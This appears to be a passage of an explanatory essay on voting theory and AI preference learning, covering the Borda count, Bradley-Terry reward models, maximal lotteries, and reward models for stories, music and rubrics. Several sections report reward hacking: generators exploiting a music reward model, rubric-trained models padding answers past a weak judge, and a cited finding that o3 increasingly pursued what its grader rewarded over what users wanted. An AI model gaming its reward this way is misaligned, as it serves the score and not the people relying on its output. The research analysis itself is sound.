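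With one copy, B can win even when almost two thirds of the judges prefer A, and with eight copies, even when 89 percent do. A developer could exploit this by entering several weaker versions of the same agent in a contest.

Judges can also exploit the rule. If two of A's three supporters pretend to like C better than B, B's total drops to 5 and A wins with 6. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that people whose choices train an AI model may have a similar reason to misreport their preferences.

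Either A or B could reasonably win. Most judges rank A first, but the other two rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability, and mentions the objection that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. A host who wants no guest to be miserable might prefer B, while someone choosing a record for a prize might prefer A.

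### Why Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

Few AI developers set out to use the Borda count, but many use the Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rank options in the same order under ideal conditions: unlimited comparisons, every pair compared equally often, and no limit on the score an option can take. Under these conditions, an option's Borda count is its average share of the votes against the others.

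The proof begins with the penalty that developers minimise when they fit the model. A slight rise in A's score changes the average penalty in proportion to

predicted win share of A − actual win share of A

where both shares are averages over A's opponents. At the best fit this difference must be zero, since otherwise a small change in the score would reduce the penalty. The model's predicted win share for every option therefore equals the actual one.

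Suppose the fitted score of B is higher than that of A. Under the model, B then has a better chance than A of beating any third option, and a better than even chance of beating A. B's predicted win share is therefore higher than A's, and so is its actual share, because predicted and actual shares are equal. This means the option with the higher score always has the higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the central step, the equality of predicted and actual wins, to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

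In the example, A gets 0.6 of the votes against each rival, for an average of 0.6. B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, for an average of 0.7. C gets 0.4 against A and 0 against B, for an average of 0.2. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, in the same order as the averages.

| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first list | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 40% | 58% |
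| B against C | 100% | 82% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most prefer A. More votes in the same proportions would not correct this, because the model's single set of scores cannot match all three percentages.

Reducing each pair to its majority verdict before fitting the model, as some developers do, would reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. TasteBench, the design benchmark, also keeps only majority verdicts. With this approach, a vote of three to two counts as much as a unanimous one.

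Real reward models don't meet the third condition because they calculate every score with the same network, so adjusting one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind, which adds up weighted features of a text, can rank one response above another even when every judge prefers the second. The Borda count never does this. The equivalence therefore describes the ranking that the fitting method is meant to produce, and a particular reward model may produce a different one.

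### What uneven sampling changes

Organisers rarely compare every pair of options equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows some options to be more common than others, provided that both options in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool. An option's Borda score is then its chance of beating a random opponent from that pool, counting half a win when it is paired with itself.

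In the example, B leads if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A leads if C makes up less. An organiser could therefore change the winner by showing C less often, even if nobody's opinion changed. Halpern and colleagues also describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many near-duplicates. To use it, someone has to decide how similar two playlists must be to count as near-duplicates, which is itself partly a matter of taste.

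If organisers choose pairs in some other way, the link with the Borda count may no longer hold. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and B. The model then has to match A's 60 percent share in that pair closely, so A ranks first. Some voting sites show new or highly ranked AI models more often than others, so their scores depend on how they choose pairs as well as on visitors' preferences.

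### Choosing by lottery

When preferences form a cycle, any single choice is arbitrary. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing at random, with calculated probabilities. The margin of X over Y is the share of judges who prefer X minus the share who prefer Y. A lottery is maximal if its average margin over every option is zero or more, so no option or other lottery can beat it on average.

In the cycle of three curators, each playlist gets a probability of one third. In the example with five judges, A beats both rivals, so the lottery always picks A, with or without C. Adding exact copies of a playlist doesn't help it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to random choice.

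Maura-Rivero and colleagues also show that Nash learning from human feedback approximates these lotteries. Developers train a model against versions of itself, instead of fitting a score to each output, until no rival's outputs would win more than half of the comparisons against it. In controlled experiments, they found that this method followed majority preferences more closely than standard training and handled cycles and irrelevant options better.

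The probabilities can be surprising when the margins in a cycle are very unequal. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) gives the margins from a 2022 school-board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so Hutchinson would get 62 percent, Resnick 5 percent, and Manigo 33 percent, even though Manigo had the fewest first-choice votes.

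Extra support can even hurt a candidate. If 100 voters moved Manigo from just below Hutchinson to just above him, her margin over him would rise from 46 to 246. But her probability of winning would fall from 33 to 27 percent, and Resnick's would rise from 5 to 22 percent.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure and two other drawbacks of maximal lotteries. The lottery doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size, and a tiny change in opinion can reverse the result. If 51 percent of people prefer A to B, the lottery always picks A, but if two in every hundred people then switch to B, it always picks B.

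Picking one judge at random and using that person's favourite would solve both problems. In the example with five judges, A would win 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. But pairwise votes alone don't provide enough information to do this. If half the judges rank the lists ABC and half rank them CBA, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them BAC and half CAB, but then A is nobody's favourite.

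Random choice has practical drawbacks too. Two hosts who make the same request may get different playlists, and neither can get the same one again except by luck. A lottery also doesn't match people with what they like. In the three-curator cycle, it gives each curator their favourite a third of the time, whereas an agent with information about their tastes could do so every time.

### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

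The rules so far count preferences without measuring how strong they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but a few need that information badly. A model trained on everyone's choices would learn not to mention the grant, which helps the majority slightly and harms the minority a great deal.

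In some cases the strength of preferences doesn't matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, Bradley-Terry scores rank options by average satisfaction if people's opinions vary in the same way around each option's average. This condition fails when one option divides people and another doesn't. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from comparisons alone.

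The five judges' rankings show why. Suppose we could measure each judge's satisfaction with a playlist on a scale from 0 to 1. A's three supporters might rate A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other two judges rate B at 1 and A at 0. A's average is then 0.36 and B's is 0.70. But A's supporters might instead rate A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the other two rate B at 0.2 and A at 0. The averages are then 0.60 for A and 0.14 for B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must pick the same playlist each time and will be badly wrong once.

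A voting rule's distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the rule delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always delivers at least half of the best achievable average. If people always report their exact order of preference, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get more encouraging results by assuming that people sometimes choose the option they like less, and do so more often when the two are close. Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in scores replaced by β times the difference in that person's own satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 1. The number β measures how reliably choices follow satisfaction. Different people can have completely different tastes, there are unlimited comparisons, and both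 options in each come independently from the same pool. The bounds depend on a quantity D:

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

The middle column of the table applies when training can move a model to any output. Developers usually keep a model close to its original behaviour, and the last column covers that case.

| Method | Distortion with free choice | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
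|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person and many options | D | D |
| Maximal lotteries and Nash-style training | D | D |
| Borda count and standard preference training | at most D², and at least about β when β is large | can grow exponentially with β |

Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, which means that people choose their least favourite option over their favourite 1 percent of the time, and makes D about 2.34. With unlimited data, Nash-style training would then always achieve at least 43 percent of the best possible average satisfaction, while the Borda count guarantees only 18 percent. If people made that mistake 10 percent of the time, the guarantees would rise to 73 percent for Nash-style training and 53 percent for the Borda count. Noisier choices help because their frequencies follow the strength of people's preferences more closely, but an evaluator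 would need to collect more choices.

Even the best method has a distortion above 1 because very different opinions can produce the same votes. Suppose about 10 percent of listeners rate playlist A at 1 and all other playlists at 0, while everyone else rates A at 0 and the other playlists at 0.05. With β at 4.6, every playlist, including A, gets half the votes in every comparison. The votes don't distinguish A from the others, yet its average satisfaction is about 0.105, compared with 0.045 for the others. Asking each person for several comparisons could reveal the small group who love A, but only if the method looks for patterns in each person's answers.

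The difference between D and D² comes from how the methods compare options. A maximal lottery at least ties with every rival, including the most satisfying option, and options that tie in votes can differ in satisfaction by at most a factor of D. The Borda winner may lose to the most satisfying option, because it only has to do better than the other options do against an average opponent. The proof has to compare the two through that opponent, so the factor of D applies twice.

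Keeping a model close to its original behaviour can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case where nearly everyone loves option C, so A and B lose to it almost every time. Most people like A slightly better than B, but a tiny minority loves B. If most comparisons involve C, the minority's votes can give B a slightly higher score than A. This does no harm if the model can choose C, but if it has to stay close to an original version that almost never produced C, training pushes it towards B, which hardly anyone likes. The case depends on a mismatch between the options people compared and the outputs the model normally produces. It is an open question whether standard training can do this badly without such a mismatch.

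If organisers can choose pairs however they like, the distortion of standard training has no limit, while Nash-style training keeps its guarantee. These are worst cases, and they don't show how much satisfaction either method loses with real users. Average satisfaction, like an average rank, can also hide a split between guests who love a playlist and guests who hate it.

### How often cycles happen

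Cycles may be too rare to worry about. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies that concluded Condorcet's paradox is probably not widespread. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 US elections, 98.7 percent of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and all 328 Australian elections they examined. In the Finnish experiment, 38 of 41 topics had a Condorcet winner.

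Panels of judges are more like small online polls than national elections, and small polls have a Condorcet winner less often. Of 22,309 polls on a free voting website, 73.6 percent had one, and those polls averaged nine options and 33 voters. Not all of the other 26 percent contained cycles, because a tie between two leading options also leaves a poll without a Condorcet winner, and ties are common when few people vote.

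A Condorcet winner is also less likely when there are more options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites simulations with 15 voters in which one existed 98 percent of the time with three options but only 59 percent with 50. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, in one model of random rankings, a cycle among the options becomes almost certain as their number grows. But a cycle among the worst options doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best one.

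Boehmer and Schaar built elections from other kinds of data, including sports results and Spotify charts, with each day or country counted as a voter. Most of these elections had a Condorcet winner. In some of the elections, the voters were criteria, such as measures of the quality of life in different cities. A judge who compares playlists by counting how many criteria favor each one is holding the same kind of election. If the criteria conflicted more than people do, the judge would run into cycles more often than a panel of people would.

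The choice of rule matters even without cycles. The example with five judges has no cycle, yet the Borda count and majority voting pick different winners. The rule also mattered in the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in Congress. Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, but the state's instant-runoff system eliminated him first because he had the fewest first-choice votes.

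A cycle in a small panel may also arise by chance. Three judges can rank three playlists in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle, so judges who ranked at random would produce one about 6 percent of the time. Even among roughly 10,000 voters, a few votes can decide whether a cycle occurs. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by only 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked Arab higher, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

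## Reward models that learn one score for everyone

Voting rules combine votes that people have already cast. AI developers also need scores for outputs nobody has voted on, so they train a reward model to predict those scores. The usual reward model gives each output one score for a given request, no matter who is asking.

The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs, by finding scores that make those choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can use the trained model to score several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N selection. They can also use reinforcement learning to train the system that produces the outputs, so that it produces high-scoring ones more often.

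### What a 60–40 vote teaches a reward model

Suppose 60 percent of listeners prefer playlist A to playlist B. Let d be A's score minus B's, and let F(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) be the share of votes the model predicts for A. The average penalty is then

−0.6 × log F(d) − 0.4 × log(1 − F(d))

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) writes the loss this way for a pool of annotators with different tastes. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the predicted share equals the actual share, which happens when d is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.693. Putting A two points ahead would give 0.927, because the model would assign a low probability to the 40 percent of votes that went against A.

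Getting this pair right therefore lowers the penalty by only 0.02. For a pair that splits 90–10, the reduction is 0.37, about 18 times as much. Learning the pairs that people agree about thus lowers the penalty far more.

The gap of 0.41 could come from two different audiences. In Dong and colleagues' setup, each annotator has a personal gap between the two outputs. If every listener's gap is 0.4 in A's favour, A gets about 60 percent of the votes. A also gets about 60 percent if six listeners in ten have a gap of 5 in A's favour and the other four have a gap of 5 in B's. A reward model would learn the same scores from both audiences.

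An agent's choice of playlist hardly matters to the first audience. In the second, an agent that always picks A disappoints four hosts in ten, when it could have pleased nearly all of them by finding out which group each belonged to. Asking the same people twice would tell the audiences apart, because listeners in the first would repeat their choice about 52 percent of the time, and those in the second about 99 percent.

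Optimizing for the scores can eliminate the answer the minority prefers. Best-of-N selection picks A every time. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(d/β). If the original model produced both equally often and β is 1, the trained model produces A 60 percent of the time, which matches A's share of the votes. If β is 0.1, it produces A 98 percent of the time.

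With more than two outputs, the scores rank them by the Borda count under ideal conditions, and no scores can fit a cycle of preferences. Dong and colleagues add that the result depends on the numerical features the reward model uses to represent each output, since two playlists with the same features must get the same score. Richer features remove this error but expose more disagreements that a single score can't fit. In their experiments, which included people's preferences for jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. Extra features shouldn't make the best possible fit worse, because a model can give them zero weight, so the higher error with more features probably came from how the models were fitted.

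### Stories with no mistakes to find

Reward models reach 95 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test that includes many answers with factual errors or unsafe content. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to test how accurate these models are when neither of the two texts being compared contains an obvious error.

Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems to marketing emails. A filter removed the roughly 15 percent that had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or that ignored the request. Eleven trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not too different.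 This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 46.8 to 62.6% | 51.2 to 55.6% |
| 14 LLM judges | 46.4 to 68.7% | 42.0 to 62.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard reward models averaged 52.7 percent and the LLM judges 53.9, barely better than guessing. The last three models are reward models that write out an analysis before choosing. Ying and colleagues report 81.8 percent accuracy for this type of model, but that is one model's result in English. The other two scored between 50 and 63 percent, and one of them is the same size as the top scorer. The top scorer's training is therefore a likelier explanation for its lead than writing an analysis. LLM judges designed to reason at length did no better than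 the other LLM judges, although all of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

The table of results also seems to contain a mistake. In the January 2026 version, two unrelated reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English accuracy overall and in seven of the eight genres. Somebody probably copied one row over the other. Leaving out both rows raises the average for standard reward models only to about 54.7 percent, so the main finding still holds. But one model, RM-Mistral-7B, was right on 62.6 percent of the 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance would produce.

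Ying and colleagues also emphasise how much accuracy varied by genre. One reward model got 18 percent of the Chinese poetry pairs right and another got 82 percent. Nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests it contains only 11 pairs. With so few pairs, a model guessing at random would score as low as 18 percent or as high as 82 percent about 7 percent of the time. The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to chance, even though there seem to be only 23 pairs. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50 percent, and three scored 17 percent. These judges apparently share a taste in scripts that differs from the annotators'.

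Part of the low accuracy may come from the labels, because a two-to-one majority is weak evidence of which text most readers would prefer. The one-point gap removes some close calls. Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because one model correctly predicted 82 percent of the English labels. The texts were also only loosely matched for length, as the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

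*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o, was right on 66.3 percent of the 1,133 sets. Some reward models did worse than guessing, and one scored 14.9 percent. These figures are not comparable with accuracy on pairs. If GPT-4o's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options, 66.3 percent would mean that it chose the preferred story over any one of the others about 86 percent of the time.

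The labels also came partly from four language models, which ranked the stories for each request. If their rankings were similar enough, their majority vote became the label after a human check. People ranked the stories from scratch only when the models strongly disagreed. Someone checking a proposed answer may accept a story they would not have chosen themselves, so the test partly measures how well a model agrees with other models.

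Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs, and its better version reached 75.0 percent. In roughly 30,000 of the pairs, the preferred story was a human original and the rejected one was a language model's deliberately flawed rewrite. They checked only 20 examples to see whether the originals were better. Existing reward models did especially badly on the part of the test where the preferred story was by a human, and StoryReward did better. But a model could get full marks on that part just by recognising human writing.

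A further experiment rules out that shortcut. The same language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 requests. Annotators ranked the stories, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. When Xia and colleagues compared StoryReward's selections with another reward model's, the annotators had ranked StoryReward's lower less than 30 percent of the time.

### Training on pairs that several models agree about

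Expert labels are expensive, so some developers have several language models judge each pair and keep only the pairs on which they all agree. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Rewarding Creativity* to train a reward model for stories. They began with more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, then added pairs judged by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but only if every model chose the same story regardless of which was shown first.

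Li and colleagues' largest reward model, which writes an analysis before choosing, agreed with screenwriters on 68.3 percent of 500 test pairs. A standard Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 54.1 percent, close to the average on WritingPreferenceBench. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60 percent. They also trained two versions of a story-writing model that differed only in the reward model. Human annotators preferred stories from the version trained with the new reward model in 62.7 percent of comparisons.

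These results support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the filter. Isolating it would require a comparison with a model trained on the same number of unfiltered pairs.

There are good reasons to filter. If a judge's answer changes when the stories swap places, it doesn't show which story is better, so dropping it removes noise. If one story has a plot hole, several models together are more likely to be right about it than any one of them alone. The filter also removed only machine-labelled pairs. Li and colleagues kept the screenwriters' labels on pairs where Gemini disagreed or changed its answer, and used them in the later stage of training.

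For matters of taste, though, the filter exaggerates agreement. Suppose three judges decide independently and each prefers the first kind of story to the second 60 percent of the time. All three choose the first kind in 21.6 percent of pairs and the second in 6.4 percent. The filter discards the other 72 percent, where the judges' disagreement would have shown that the preference was weak. Among the remaining pairs, the split is 77–23. A reward model trained on them learns a score gap of 1.22 instead of 0.41, which is three times too large. With five judges, it would be five times too large.

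Real language models don't judge independently. If they share a bias, as they seem to on English scripts, they will agree on the wrong answer and the filter will keep the pair. One inexpensive check would be to give screenwriters a random sample of both the kept and the discarded pairs. If the screenwriters disagreed as often about the kept pairs as about the discarded ones, the models' agreement would be weak evidence of human taste.

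### A reward model for music

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a reward model for music that software generates from a written prompt. TuneJury combines numerical descriptions of the clip and the prompt, which existing models supply, into a single score. Its training loss counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. The data came from four public sources:

| Source | Pairs | Judges | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
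|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15,600 | Crowdworkers | 67.4% |
| SongEval | 2,986 | Professional musicians | 90.8% |
| MusicPrefs | 2,515 | Crowdworkers | 71.8% |
| Music Arena | 699 | Visitors to the site | 80.0% (only 20 pairs) |

Overall, TuneJury predicted the preferred clip in 70.9 percent of 2,035 held-out pairs. The pairs from SongEval raised this figure, and without them accuracy was about 68 percent. SongEval contains ratings of single songs, and Kim and colleagues paired only songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point, which left out the close calls.

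Listeners in the four sources also answered different questions. In AIME, they chose both the clip they preferred and the one that better fitted the prompt, and TuneJury apparently treats the two answers as the same kind of vote. MusicPrefs' crowdworkers never saw the prompts. Perhaps as a result, TuneJury's score depends mostly on how a clip sounds. When Kim and colleagues hid the prompts from TuneJury, its choice changed in only 169 of the 2,035 pairs. It was right in 89 of these with the prompt and 80 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A pleasant clip that doesn't fit its prompt might therefore get a high score.

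Accuracy rises with the difference between the two scores. It was about 46 percent for the tenth of pairs with the smallest differences, no better than guessing, and about 97 percent for the tenth with the largest, many of them from SongEval. A developer can therefore treat a small difference as a warning that the choice is uncertain. But a small difference can't show whether listeners would be indifferent or divided, because AIME, the largest source, apparently has only one vote per question on each pair.

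To estimate how often people would match visitors' votes, two of the project's authors judged 30 pairs from a separate set of 1,340 Music Arena votes. They matched the visitor's vote 19 and 21 times, or 63 and 70 percent, while TuneJury matched 71.9 percent of the full set. Twenty matches out of 30 would fit a true rate between about 49 and 81 percent, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether TuneJury is better or worse than a person. The two authors agreed with each other 26 times, more often than either agreed with the visitors. They may have similar tastes because they work in the same field, or the visitors' votes may be noisy.

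TuneJury's accuracy also declined as new music generators appeared. It agreed with about 54 percent of Music Arena votes from February and March 2026 and 64 percent from April. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the fall to votes that were harder to predict. They could recover about 5 points by using about 100 new votes to shift all of a generator's scores up or down. This corrects a general bias for or against a generator, but it can't improve the choice between two clips from the same generator.

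### Raising the score without improving the music

Kim and colleagues then used TuneJury to improve the output of several generators. They also used other software to measure how closely each clip matched its prompt and how far each set of clips was from a reference collection of 706 existing tracks.

The simplest experiment generated up to 32 clips for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The top score can't fall as the number of clips grows, and it rose by less with each doubling. Listeners' liking for the chosen clip would probably rise less than its score. If scores and a listener's liking both followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.5, the best-scoring of 32 clips would be about 2.1 standard deviations above average on score, but only about 1 above average on liking. The rest of its lead in score would be error that happened to favour that clip.

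In this simple model, a higher score still means a better clip on average. Reward exploitation begins when the highest scores go to outputs that people would not like, often because those outputs are unlike anything in the training votes. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which researchers trained systems against a learned reward model and checked the results with a second reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the second model's scores.

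Kim and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in music. For two generators, they repeatedly adjusted the random noise each clip starts from to raise TuneJury's score. For a third, FluxAudio-S, they generated 900 clips and retrained the generator on the 90 highest-scoring ones.

| Generator | TuneJury score | Match with prompt (higher is better) | Distance from existing music |
|---|---|---|---|
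| TangoFlux, adjusted noise | −0.98 to 0.58 | 0.150 to 0.193 | 4.26 to 2.05 |
| SAO-small, adjusted noise | 0.16 to 0.40 | 0.196 to 0.189 | 1.07 to 1.57 |
| FluxAudio-S, slowest retraining | −0.26 to −0.10 | 0.092 to 0.111 | 1.76 to 2.05 |
| FluxAudio-S, fastest retraining | −0.26 to 0.15 | 0.092 to 0.116 | 1.76 to 2.43 |

TangoFlux started with low scores and improved on all three measures. SAO-small started with higher scores, which rose further, but its clips moved away from existing music and matched their prompts slightly less well. Retraining FluxAudio-S also moved its music away from the reference collection, especially at the fastest rate, though the match with the prompts improved a little. When the researchers repeated the slowest retraining for several rounds, even the TuneJury score collapsed, and by the third round it was lower than before any retraining.

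Kim and colleagues call the results for SAO-small and FluxAudio-S a classic pattern of reward exploitation. They may be right, but these measurements did not involve listeners. Music can differ from 706 reference tracks without being worse, and someone bored with those tracks might prefer it. SAO-small's results also come from only 30 prompts, and the match between its music and those prompts fell by less than 0.01. Even the gains for TangoFlux are less certain than they look, because the software behind the other two measures also supplies TuneJury's input. Playing people clips from before and after the change would show directly whether they think the music got better or worse.

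They also argue that the exploitation is evidence that TuneJury measures real preferences, since random noise would not produce it. But optimizing music for loudness would also steadily raise a loudness score while other measures got worse. TuneJury's accuracy on held-out votes is much better evidence.

A system can also learn about its grader during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later versions of the model were more likely than earlier ones to do what they believed the grader rewarded, even when they believed users or developers wanted something else.

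### Rewards made from checklists

Instead of learning a score from votes, developers can write a list of criteria for each request and reward outputs for meeting them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The corresponding weights were 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is

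total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

A rubric for the dinner playlist might make it essential to include the named song and stay under an hour, important not to repeat an artist, and optional to include a song the guests won't know. A loud song during coffee would be a pitfall. A list that repeats an artist and has no unfamiliar songs, but gets everything else right, would score 2.9 / 3.9, or 0.74.

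Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea on medical and scientific questions. The best variant had the judge read the whole rubric and then give one overall rating. On a medical benchmark, a model trained this way scored 35.9 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for one trained on ratings without a rubric. The models writing the rubrics could consult reference answers. Without them, the score fell to 32.0 percent, almost the same as the 31.7 percent for a judge that compared each response with the reference answer. Matters of taste, such as a dinner playlist, have no reference answers, so rubrics may help less with them. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each.

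People can read and correct a rubric, which they can't easily do with a learned score. For example, a host who wants three Nina Simone songs on her playlist can delete the rule "no repeated artists."

But training against a rubric can make responses worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger language models check the results. When a weak judge scored the responses during training, many of the gains were false. By the end of training on medical questions, the three checkers unanimously rejected 65 percent of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, up from 39 percent near the start. The judge had often accepted a response that met only part of a criterion.

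A stronger judge made far fewer such mistakes, but the rubrics were also flawed. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical responses to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding, so the model learned to write longer responses with more claims.

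All of these judges were language models, and human readers might disagree with them. However, LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so that bias doesn't easily explain their preference for the shorter originals. A playlist agent could fail in a similar way by including a song for every mood in the rubric, even if the songs don't fit together.

Developers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one template that satisfies the full list. But if nobody thought to include a fault in the full list, a random part of the list can't penalise it either.

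Small details of the scoring software can also affect what a model learns. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses rubrics to train models for open-ended writing, and gives a text a reward of 0.4 if the judge fails to return a valid score. A text that deserved less than 0.4 would get a higher reward if it caused the judge to fail, and training could reinforce whatever caused the failure.

Rubrics also don't remove the problem of one score for everyone, because somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose two curators agree that dinner music should be quiet enough for conversation and familiar to the guests. One gives quietness a weight of 1.0 and familiarity 0.3, and the other does the reverse. After dividing by the total weight, a quiet list of unfamiliar songs scores 0.77 with the first curator and 0.23 with the second. Averaging their weights gives it 0.5, the same as a loud list of familiar songs, although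 each curator clearly prefers one of the two lists.

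## Reward models that keep the disagreement

Averaging two curators' rubric weights hides that one wanted quiet music and the other wanted familiar songs. Several research groups have built reward models that keep such differences. Testing these models requires data with many judgments of each item.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected data of this kind for *Artificial Hivemind*. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 requests to chatbots that have no single right answer. For 50 of the requests, people rated 750 responses from 1 to 5 and chose between 500 pairs of responses. Twenty-five people judged each response and each pair, for a total of 31,250 judgments. The table shows the correlations between three automatic scorers' rankings and the average human judgment.

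| Scorer | All 750 responses | 45 most disputed responses | All 500 pairs | 400 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Skywork-Gemma reward model, v0.2 | 0.39 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Every correlation is lower on the disputed items. GPT-4o's preferences had almost no correlation with people's after Jiang and colleagues removed the 20% of pairs that caused the least disagreement.

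Any scorer would show some of this drop. A pair counts as disputed when votes are almost evenly divided, so the average preference is close to zero in all the most disputed pairs, leaving little to predict. Similarly, a response that receives every rating from 1 to 5 equally often must average about 3. The average of 25 such ratings also has a standard error of about 0.28 points, which may be as large as the real differences between disputed responses. The results therefore show that a single score gives little useful information about disputed responses, but not that the models judge them badly.

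Jiang and colleagues also argue that reward models give clearly different scores to responses that people like about equally, so a model trained on those scores learns to favour one of them for no good reason.

LLM judges can cause the same problem. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but much more likely to pick a side when they judged two short answers arguing for opposite views, even though they could declare a tie. The judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation, so they may have picked the better-argued answer rather than a side. Training a model on their verdicts could still teach it a preference that people as a group don't have.

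### Do language models all give the same answer?

A reward model that captures each user's taste is of little use if all the outputs it can choose from are alike. Jiang and colleagues claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and call this the "Artificial Hivemind". They had 25 models answer 100 requests 50 times each, then measured the similarity of the answers with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with 1 as the highest possible score. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Averages for answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their main example, a request for a metaphor about time, they report that the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

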